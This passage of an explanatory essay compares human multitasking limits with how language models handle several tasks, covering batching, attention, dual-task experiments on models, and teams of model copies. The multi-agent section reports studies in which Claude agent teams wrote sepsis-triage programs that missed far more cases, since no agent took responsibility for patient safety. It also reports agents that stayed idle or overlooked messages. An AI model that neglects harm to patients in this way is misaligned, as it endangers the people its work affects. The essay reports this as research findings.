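Pashler describes experiments that confirm both predictions. In one, people pressed keys according to the size of a shape. Scrambling the order of the keys slowed responses by about 60 ms whatever the gap. In another, pressing three keys instead of one in the first task made people finish it about 489 ms later. Their spoken response to the second stimulus came only 64 ms later, so carrying out a response barely delays the next decision.

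Retrieving something from memory also has to wait, as do some demanding kinds of perception, such as mentally rotating a letter to see whether it is a mirror image. Simpler perception can happen during another task. People who were choosing a response to a tone could search a briefly shown display for a green T almost as accurately as when the tone had come much earlier.

### The case for shared capacity

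In the main rival account, which Daniel Kahneman applied to these experiments in 1973, people divide a limited mental capacity between tasks, so both continue but more slowly. This fits the experience of a driver who pays less attention to a conversation when traffic gets heavy. The time of the second response cannot always show which account is right. In the table, the "taking turns" column follows Pashler's account, and the "sharing" column assumes that each decision proceeds at half speed whenever both are under way.

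| Gap between stimuli | Taking turns: first and second response times | Sharing: first and second response times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 350 and 500 ms | 500 and 500 ms |
| 50 ms | 350 and 450 ms | 450 and 450 ms |
| 100 ms | 350 and 400 ms | 400 and 400 ms |
| 150 ms or more | 350 and 350 ms | 350 and 350 ms |

The second response takes equally long whether the two tasks share capacity or take turns, but sharing would slow the first response. In many experiments the first response is hardly slower, which favours taking turns. But experimenters usually tell people to answer the first stimulus as fast as they can, so people who could share their capacity might choose not to.

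Pashler therefore ran an experiment in which people gave the two tasks equal weight. Some made both responses together in a fixed rhythm. Most answered one task well before the other, as if they had to take turns. *Dual-task interference with equal task emphasis* (2003) reports the same two patterns in two further experiments. Pashler conceded that a single study could not rule out sharing. People may also take turns by choice. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes theories in which making the decisions one at a time is a strategy rather than a fixed property of the mind.

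### What practice changes

If taking turns is only a strategy, people might learn to do without it. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) tested eight students and later excluded one for making too many errors. The students heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". A circle appeared in one of three positions at the same moment as the tone, and the students pressed the matching key. The two tasks had equal priority, and fast correct answers earned money.

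In the first session that combined the tasks, doing both at once slowed the tone task by 121 ms and the circle task by 46 ms, compared with blocks of trials containing only one task. By the last session, when each student had done each task 2,064 times, the slowdowns were 11 ms and 4 ms, too small to distinguish from zero.

This could happen even if people can make only one decision at a time. The circle task took 283 ms and the tone task 456 ms, so the students may have finished deciding about the circle before they were ready to decide about the tone. In the worked example, adding 150 ms to the time needed to perceive one stimulus removes all the waiting, even when both stimuli appear together. Schumacher and colleagues therefore made the visual task harder, so that the two tasks took about equally long, and recruited eleven new students. By the sixth session, some of them could do both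 tasks together with almost no slowdown, but on average the students were still 96 ms slower on one task and 56 ms slower on the other.

The group also had the original students answer the tone first and the circle second, and the delay came back. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the delay comes from how people schedule their work to follow instructions. But the instruction forced the students to hold back a response they would normally have made sooner, so the experiment shows only that some of the delay is optional. According to *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking*, the limits sometimes persist even after extensive training. Two thousand repetitions of a three-key task also do little to prepare someone to handle two unfamiliar problems at once.

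### Switching tasks and keeping track of them

People also slow down when they switch between tasks. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, had people view pairs of characters and classify either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a vowel or consonant. In most of the experiments the task changed on every second trial, so people always knew when a switch was coming, but they were still slower just after it. Up to 0.6 seconds of preparation reduced the delay, but much of it remained even after 1.2 seconds. This remaining delay occurred only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people cannot finish switching until they see something that belongs to the new task. The delay was longer when the display also contained a character associated with the other task.

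In *Component processes in task switching*, LaPlume, Reimers and Wiseheart (2022) used online tests from 12,533 people to separate the parts of this cost. Participants judged faces by emotion or gender, depending on which word appeared on the screen.

| Situation | Added time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only one question, same word as before | | 534 ms |
| Question could change but did not | 219 ms | 753 ms |
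| New word for the same question ("feeling" instead of "emotion") | 174 ms | 927 ms |
| New question | 183 ms | 1,110 ms |

Being ready to switch added more time than the switch itself, and together they more than doubled the response time. The true delay may be longer, because LaPlume and colleagues excluded 12,629 of the 29,242 completed tests for high error rates, and many of the people who took those tests may have found switching especially hard.

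To be ready to switch between two tasks, a person has to keep both sets of instructions in working memory, which is small. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded that adults can hold only about four chunks at once when they can't rehearse them. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a unit, so a chess player may hold a familiar arrangement of several pieces as one chunk. If two tasks each required three chunks, a person could keep either task in mind but not both at once.

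A few people seem to multitask without doing worse. Watson and Strayer (2010), in *Supertaskers*, tested 200 people in a driving simulator, with and without a demanding memory task. The great majority did worse when they combined the two, but five people (2.5%) did not. According to Bruce Bower of *Science News*, the five braked quickly and kept a safe distance while solving simple sums and remembering words heard over a hands-free phone. They may just be exceptionally good at using the many idle fractions of a second in several minutes of driving, rather than able to make two decisions at the same instant.

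### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how fast people process information when they act, remember or think. They measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist copying a text at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the characters are random, which suggests they rely on this predictability.

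The estimate does not depend on how fast people move their fingers. In one competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. By comparison, the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

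These rates count only differences that affect the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could raise the figure considerably.

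A person could in principle divide 10 bits per second among five conversations, so a low rate alone does not show that people do one task at a time. To argue that they do, Zheng and Meister cite the refractory period and everyday evidence. People at a noisy party follow one conversation, although hearing all of them would be more useful, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. They regard the reason for this limit as an open question. One suggestion is that the earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal that could be in only one place and take only one path had no use for several trains of thought.

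Speed and parallelism are separate in machines too. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces roughly 200 bits per second by the same calculation used for the typist. That is twenty times the human figure, but the model still writes one token at a time.

### One model, many users

A company that runs a language model can answer many people at once by batching their requests. To produce a token, the server's chips must read the model's weights from memory, which for a single user takes much longer than the arithmetic that follows. But once the chips have read a weight, they can use it in the calculations for dozens of users. Suppose reading all the weights takes 20 ms. One user then gets at most 50 tokens a second. If 32 users share each reading, each still gets nearly 50, and the server produces almost 1,600 in total. As the company adds users,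 the arithmetic or the memory needed for their separate contexts becomes the limit, and everyone's answers slow down.

Each request has its own context window, and no text passes between them. One person's request for a poem does not make the model worse at another person's tax question, apart from tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a word. The nearest human equivalent is a call centre staffed by identical employees. Fitts and his colleagues saw no remedy for the human limit except to assign more people, and batching does this cheaply for a model. Batching shows how much work the service can handle, but not how well the model performs when two tasks share one context.

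### Reading a whole context in parallel

Most current language models use a calculation called attention, which is only loosely related to human attention. For each token, the model calculates how relevant every earlier token is, gives each a share so that the shares add up to one, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. When the model processes the word "she" in a letter about a surgeon, for example, it may give a large share to the surgeon's name several lines earlier. A large model makes many such calculations side by side. In a document of 1,000 tokens, each calculation covers about 500,000 pairs of tokens, and the chips can work on these pairs in parallel because the whole text is already available.

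A language model's parallel reading is closer to human perception than to multitasking. The eye sends the brain about a million signals in parallel, but a person still follows one train of thought. A language model likewise reads in parallel and then writes one token at a time. But its design has no equivalent of Pashler's deciding stage, which handles one task at a time, and the calculation behind a single token can draw on material from several tasks at once.

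If anything, attention looks more like shared capacity, because giving one passage a larger share leaves less for the others. A model makes so many of these calculations that this may not hurt its performance, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Several tasks in one request

Suppose a user asks a model, in one request, to translate a letter and check the sums in an invoice. The letter, the invoice and both instructions are in the same context window, but the model has only one stream of output, so it has to finish one task before starting the other or alternate between them. If each answer is 300 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second, each answer takes 6 seconds to write. The user would wait 12 seconds for both, but could have them in 6 by sending two separate requests at the same time.

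The content of one task can also interfere with the other. A figure from the invoice might appear in the translation, or the model might fail to follow one instruction while following the other. Pashler lists this interference, called cross-talk, as another possible reason people perform worse when they do two tasks at once. Isolated requests prevent it because neither context contains anything from the other task.

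| Form of parallelism | What the tasks share | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Many isolated requests | The weights | A team of identical people |
| Reading one context | Usually there is only one task | Taking in a scene |
| Several tasks in one request | Weights, context and output | One person multitasking |

A model is in the position of a person who is multitasking only when a single request contains several tasks. Even then, multitasking may affect it differently. People under time pressure respond later, but a model usually uses about the same computation on an easy token as on a hard one, so it has no direct equivalent of a slow decision. It may instead make more mistakes or reason at greater length before it answers. Dual-task experiments on models therefore need to compare accuracy as well as time.

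### Listening while speaking, and working while a tool runs

An ordinary chatbot has something like an extreme refractory period. If a user sends a second message while the model is answering the first, the software either holds the message until the answer is finished or cuts the answer short.

Some speech models can listen and speak at the same time. Every 80 ms, Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of its own, so it can respond when interrupted mid-sentence. People can do this too, and Pashler's account allows it, because perceiving one thing can overlap with responding to another. But holding a conversation is a single task, so a stricter test would have the model discuss holiday plans while counting how often a bell rings in the background, and compare its performance on each task with how well it does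 that task alone.

Agents can also overlap their work. Suppose a coding agent starts a set of software tests that takes five minutes, and the harness lets it write documentation in the meantime, which takes three. Both tasks finish in about five minutes instead of eight. The model still produces one stream of text, but it works while the tool runs. When the test results arrive, the harness adds them to the context, and the model has to return to the code with the documentation still in that context. A person making that switch would be slower and more error-prone at first. The harness could avoid the switch by giving the documentation to a second copy of the model with its own context, but the two copies would then have to exchange messages whenever one's work depended on the other's.

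## What happens when one model is given two tasks at once

Language models usually do worse when one request contains two tasks. The loss is often small, and part of it can come from the longer prompt rather than the extra work. In the better-controlled experiments published in 2026, the loss ranged from nothing to about a third. It is still unclear whether this happens because the tasks compete for limited capacity inside the model or because the model applies instructions to the wrong part of the request.

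### Separating extra work from extra text

A dual-task experiment on a model puts both tasks in the same request. Adding the second task makes the prompt longer, and models often do worse with longer prompts, so the experiment needs a control prompt of the same length with little or no extra work. Only a drop in performance beyond that seen with the control prompt counts as dual-task interference.

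Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how far models could count a row of identical items. One open model, Qwen3.6 35B, could count only about half as far when an easy control passage came before the row. Real second tasks reduced its range no more than the control passage did, so without the control, the whole loss would have looked like an effect of multitasking.

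### Counting while doing something else

In Dai and Fan's counting test, a model gets a string of repeated items, such as the letter *a* separated by commas, and has to say how many items there are. Each item changes the total, but the text doesn't record the running total. Dai and Fan tested increasingly long strings, with tools disabled, and defined a model's counting limit as the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. Across 205 models, the median limit was about 50 items and the highest was 627. Letting a model reason before answering did not change the median.

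Dai and Fan then gave two models from 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, another task before the string. One task was to follow a chain of links. The others were to apply a stated rule to a row or grid of digits and report a total, at 60% of the size the model could handle when given that task alone. Two controls of similar length used a grid with the answer printed in the prompt and a passage with an easy question about it. They measured each counting limit five times.

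| Task before the string | Gemini 3.7 Flash: average limit | Claude Sonnet 5: average limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 95 |
| Control: grid with printed answer | 324 | 88 |
| Control: passage and question | 367 | 85 |
| Chain of links | 332 | 63 |
| Rule on a row | 387 | 87 |
| Rule on a grid | 291 | 84 |

The clearest decline was in Claude Sonnet 5, which lost a third of its counting range when given the chain, even though it followed the chain correctly every time. The grid lowered Gemini's limit by 19%, but the evidence that the grid caused this is weak. Gemini's results varied so much that Dai and Fan could not distinguish the grid from the control with the printed answer. The difference from counting alone had a *p*-value of 0.03, but with three tasks and two models, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in six.

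Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well with the grid as with the controls, but it got the grid right only 65% of the time. Scoring only the counting would not have shown this. When Dai and Fan first measured each combination once, the rule on a row seemed to lower the limits by 36% and 28%. But over five measurements, Gemini did slightly better with the rule than without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 did no worse than with the controls.

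The symbols in the string have a much larger effect than any of these. One model could count to 89 with commas between the items, but only to 19 with section signs (§).

### Formatting rules that models stop following

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something planned for later, such as passing on a message. People forget such plans more often when they are busy. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested three models for a similar pattern, using 90 prompts that each combined a short piece of work with a formatting rule, such as writing only in capitals or ending with a certain phrase. Mittal then added other tasks to the same prompts, and a program checked whether the whole response still followed the rule.

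| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| One trivia question | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| One multiple-choice question | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| One arithmetic problem | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| Summary of a news article | 78% | 79% | 87% |

With five arithmetic problems, all three models followed the rule 17 to 20 percentage points less often, but the decline was uneven. DeepSeek and Llama did better with three problems than with one. Mittal did not include a control that added text without adding work. Responses also grew from an average of about 540 tokens with no added task to 1,150 with five problems, so the models had more chances to break a rule.

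"Forgetting" describes these failures loosely, because the rule stays in the context window the whole time. Mittal read the 187 responses in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In about 90% of them, the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in another. One prompt asked o4-mini for exactly three dog names as bullet points, and then for the answer to a problem about balloons. The model listed three names but used four more bullet points for its arithmetic, so the program counted seven and failed the response. Another prompt asked for a song ending in "Peace!" with no words after it, and then for a summary of an article. The model ended the song correctly but put the summary after it, as a person might well have done.

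When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with rules against using certain words hardly fell in any model. Mittal attributes the difference to timing, since a model can apply a ban at every token but has to wait until the end of the response to add a phrase. Another possible explanation is that adding a task moves the end of the response, so a model that correctly ends the original task with the phrase can still break the rule. Mittal used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the exact figures are uncertain.

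Mittal also tested prompts that stated the rule prominently at the top and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to at least 90% in every case, but these prompts left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. With one arithmetic problem, the average response was 317 tokens, down from 624. In a separate experiment with one to five rules per prompt, Mittal compared the same kinds of prompt with and without a reminder. The reminder raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points on average, and in some cases compliance fell.

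The formatting rules also affected accuracy on the added tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 93% of single arithmetic problems without a formatting rule and 86% with one. When it had chains of three problems and a rule to follow, its accuracy was only 27%. Mittal did not test chains without a rule, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the additional problems.

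Extra work is also a poor explanation for the 27%, because o4-mini scored 54% on chains of five problems with a rule, twice as high as on chains of three. The scoring may have contributed, because the program took the last number in the response as the answer, so a number after the solution could make a correct response count as wrong. A limit of 2,048 tokens could also have cut some responses short. The multiple-choice results are more reliable, because the main addition was a short rule. All three models lost between 6 and 10 points on these questions.

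### Understanding a sentence while adding numbers

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used a stricter control. They mixed sums into sentences, alternating words with numbers and symbols, and asked a yes-or-no question about the meaning. Some sentences were plausible, such as one about a bartender blending a cocktail, and others reversed the roles so that the cocktail blended the bartender. People under strain rely more on plausibility and less on grammar, so they tend to misread the implausible sentences.

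Each model read the sentences without the sums, with the sums and instructions to ignore them, and with the sums and instructions to solve them before answering. The last two conditions used the same jumbled text, so the jumbling could not explain any difference between them.

Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread more implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did about as badly when they were supposed to ignore the sums as when they had to solve them. Comparing results from solving the sums only with results on sentences without sums would have suggested that doing two tasks at once hurt all seven models' reading.

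Emura and Sugawara also gave this test to 33 native English speakers, using only sums of two one-digit numbers because harder ones were too difficult. They then applied the same accuracy requirements as for the models, which left 14 people.

| Condition | People, plausible sentences | People, implausible sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No sums | 95% | 92% |
| Sums to ignore | 88% | 84% |
| Sums to solve | 82% | 75% |

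About half of the human loss came from the jumbled text. Solving the sums widened the gap between plausible and implausible sentences for people, as it did for the three OpenAI models, but Emura and Sugawara considered the group too small for statistical tests. The people who remained were also unusually good at doing both tasks, because the researchers had removed those who were not.

### Small second tasks and extra questions

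In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on word problems, chains of facts and analogies. Each model also had to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26. These instructions added only a sentence or two to prompts that already contained several problems, so the extra length probably explains little of the loss in performance.

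| Main task | Alone | Remembering words | Counting "the" | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

The averages for word problems combine opposite effects. Having to remember three words lowered the scores of four models by 1 to 6 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 58.5% to 73%. Limited capacity cannot explain an improvement, so the added instruction probably changed how Llama approached the problems. Gupta and colleagues scored only the main task, so a model could have done well by neglecting the other.

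The order of the text mattered much more. When Gupta and colleagues mixed up the statements of different word problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt contained the same statements and no extra task.

They also tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. The prompt contained the relevant text and four other passages or papers. The models answered one question, either on its own or along with a second task, which was to summarise the other material or answer questions about it. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the main answer matched a reference answer.

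| Model and material | One question | With summaries | With extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contracts | 59.7 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, contracts | 71.3 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5, papers | 42.3 | 39.1 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, papers | 29.9 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

GPT-5 lost nearly a third of its score on papers when it had to answer extra questions. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B also lost more from extra questions than from having to write summaries, on both kinds of material. Summarising four papers is hardly less work than answering questions about them, but the extra questions are much more like the main one, which makes the answers easier to mix up.

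### Switching from text to pictures

A conversation can also move from one task to another. In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) studied this in four models that accept both text and images: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral. Each model received one, three or five solved examples, then a new problem from either the same task or a different one.

Models scored 19% to 43% lower on image problems after five text examples than after five image examples of the right task. In the opposite direction, from images to text, the loss was only 1% to 8%. More text examples increased the loss on image problems in all four models. Whether both tasks required reasoning made little difference.

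Part of the loss came from the style of the answers. After text examples, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to questions about pictures averaged 3.7 words instead of 1.7. Where it had answered "yes", it might now write a full sentence about the leaves being large. The content was right, but the answer was scored against the short form.

Switching tasks mainly slows people down, and the tasks in the human experiments differ in little except the rule. In *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026), for example, people judge a digit either by its size or by whether it is odd, depending on the shape shown before it.

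When Kawarada and colleagues changed the rule, they often changed the material and the form of the answer too, and the model did not see solved examples of the new task. Their figures therefore combine the effect of switching with the effect of lacking those examples. They also tested only one problem after each switch, so they could not tell whether models recover by the next problem, as people largely do.

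### Limited capacity or confused instructions

If two tasks compete for a limited capacity, a harder second task should reduce performance more, even when the instructions are clear. If the model instead misinterprets its instructions, the drop in performance should depend on how similar the tasks are and how clearly the prompt separates them.

The strongest evidence for competition between tasks comes from Emura and Sugawara. The three models that did worse when given both tasks made the most errors when the sums had 30-digit numbers. This count included only sentences that the models had interpreted correctly when they could ignore the sums, so the presence of longer numbers alone is unlikely to explain the errors. However, the models had to write out the sums before answering, and the extra text between the sentence and the answer may also have contributed.

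Claude Sonnet 5's trouble with the chain of links also suggests that the two tasks compete, because the model followed the chain correctly every time and so presumably understood the instructions. But the grid was apparently harder, since the model often got it wrong, and it disrupted the counting far less. The limits with the chain were also oddly uniform, between 62 and 64 in all five measurements. The limit was also 63 or 64 in two other measurements, one with the reading control and one with no second task. The chain may reliably trigger a breakdown that otherwise happens occasionally, rather than use up part of some capacity. Dai and Fan say they cannot tell from their results whether the tasks share a resource or interfere in some other way.

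Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of load inside the five small models. They trained a classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, prompts made harder by irrelevant material, similar material, scrambled order or vague references. It did no better than chance at recognising prompts with a second task. After training on only four pairs of prompts with and without a second task, it recognised them almost perfectly. This suggests that second tasks change the internal activity in a different way from the other kinds of load, which counts against the idea that everything that makes a prompt harder draws on one general capacity.

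Mittal suggests that the added task dominates the model's internal state and weakens the influence of the formatting rule. That would be a form of competition, but the study did not look inside the models, and most of the failures seem to come from different interpretations of how much of the response the rule covered. Confusion also fits the damage done by extra questions and the long answers about pictures. It does not explain the results for the sums and the chain well, because the instructions there were clear. Each explanation is probably right for some tasks. Clearer prompts or separate requests should reduce confusion, but a clearer prompt would not remove a limit on capacity.

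### Newer models and human comparisons

Some newer models still do worse when given two tasks at once. Claude Sonnet 5 does in the counting test, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, do with contracts and papers. The models in the formatting, sentence and picture studies date from 2024 and 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026 on two tasks at once, so it is unknown how much worse those models do.

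Larger models may be less vulnerable to at least one related problem. *CogBattery* (2026) includes a text version of the Stroop test, in which the test-taker names the colour of a word that is also the name of a colour. When the two conflicted, models were right 55.5% of the time and people 92.5%. Models gave the word instead of the colour on 37.6% of these trials, compared with 4.2% for people. Among nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap on this error was about 9 points, and only four of the nine showed it. The Stroop test involves two competing answers to one question rather than two tasks, so the result may not apply to multitasking.

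Fourteen people took the same test as the models, reading sentences while adding, but no people took the counting, formatting or picture tests. Gupta and colleagues leave a matched human study to future work. These experiments therefore show that models can lose accuracy when they do two things at once, but only the sentence test allows even a rough comparison with how much accuracy people lose.

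## Splitting work among many copies of a model

A developer can keep two tasks from interfering with each other by giving each to a separate copy of the model. Teams of copies can do much better than a single agent on work that splits into independent parts, but they tend to do worse when each step depends on the one before. They also use more computation, and they fail in some of the ways human organisations do, such as when one copy leaves a safety check to another.

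### How a team of copies works

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to buy a company. The agent acts as coordinator and writes separate instructions for researching the company's accounts, lawsuits and competitors. The harness starts a copy of the model for each set of instructions. Each copy has its own context window and reports back when it finishes. The coordinator reads the three reports, asks for corrections if they conflict, and writes one answer. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for laboratories, has a similar structure. According to R&D World, a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for individual tasks, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the user gets the results.

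People can't be copied, so a manager who wants three analysts has to find and brief them, and each will know different things. Software can start a hundred copies of a model almost at once, all with the same training, and stop them when the job is over. But the copies don't share their reasoning. If the copy reading about lawsuits finds a debt that is missing from the accounts, the copy reading the accounts won't have that information unless it gets a message.

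### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. If *p* is the share of the work that can be split and *n* is the number of copies, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be split among copies. With 100 copies, the shared part takes 0.9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9.2 times as fast. A thousand copies would raise the speed-up only to 9.9 times, and no number of copies could raise it above 10.

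The formula leaves out coordination time. If the coordinator needs 6 minutes to brief each copy and read its report, 100 copies add 10 hours and the speed-up falls to 4.8. Thirty copies would finish sooner, with a speed-up of about 6.3. Beyond 30, each new copy takes more time to coordinate than it saves.

### Single agents and teams on the same tasks

Amdahl's law describes a team's speed, not the quality of its answers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total number of reasoning steps. The table shows average success rates for single agents and two of the four kinds of team.

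| Task | Single agent | Copies that never communicate | Copies with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among copies. One can study regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, and the coordinator combines what they find. Crafting an object, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place, and craft. A coordinator still split this into three jobs, one of which was checking an inventory that every copy could already see. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at crafting.

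Amdahl's law assumes that each new copy adds capacity, but this experiment kept the total budget the same, so more copies meant fewer steps for each. The results therefore show the losses from coordination better than the gains a company could get by paying for more computation.

Teams also took more turns per task. A single agent took about 7, a coordinated team 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with direct messages between copies 44. Success per token was 3.1 times worse for the coordinated team than for the single agent, and 5 times worse for the combined team. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a "coordination tax", meaning that copies have to compress their information into messages and lose detail in doing so.

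They also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If that holds generally, stronger models should gain less from teamwork on any given set of tasks, although people will give them harder ones. Teams don't always help below that level either, since adding a coordinator made results worse on the command-line tasks, where single agents completed only 34%. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks.

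Adding agents to a team eventually stops helping. In the web research tests, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built applications, each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, while the team's total kept rising with size. Tokens per agent is a measure of cost, so a team of that size may not be the fastest or most accurate.

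### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team of agents can finish every part of a job and still produce something that a single agent would have rejected. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

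In the team version, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The loss was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview instead lost the least, 3 points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17.

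Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others are there to deal with it. To look for it in the sepsis teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

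Each coder was, in a sense, doing as it was told, and nobody had told any of them to look after the whole program. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also cause harm.

The best single remedy was making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work added 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they did not test the whole program more often. Combining the two remedies added 32 points and brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. The combination also worked for the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help,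 even when the reviewers' instructions were about safety. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible did not reliably help either.

### Agents that share a resource

Agents working for different people can get in each other's way even when every request is sensible. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The first two rows of the table give the value achieved as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

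| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test and merge code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and booked trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

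Many agents did nothing. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the problem was often timing. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the message was in that agent's context only about half to two-thirds of the time when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

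More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that shared only patient notes and a calendar succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for those that could also message each other. Clearer rules, which told agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from relatives, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, higher than that of a coordinator without those rules. In the computing budget task, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator.

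These experiments used a lot of computation. Running 74 scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 copies took about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario.

Another problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the model Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Any difference between agents can help them spread out, and people in a group already differ in many ways. The numbers had no effect on Claude Haiku agents, which all kept choosing the same option.

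### A search with 950 agents

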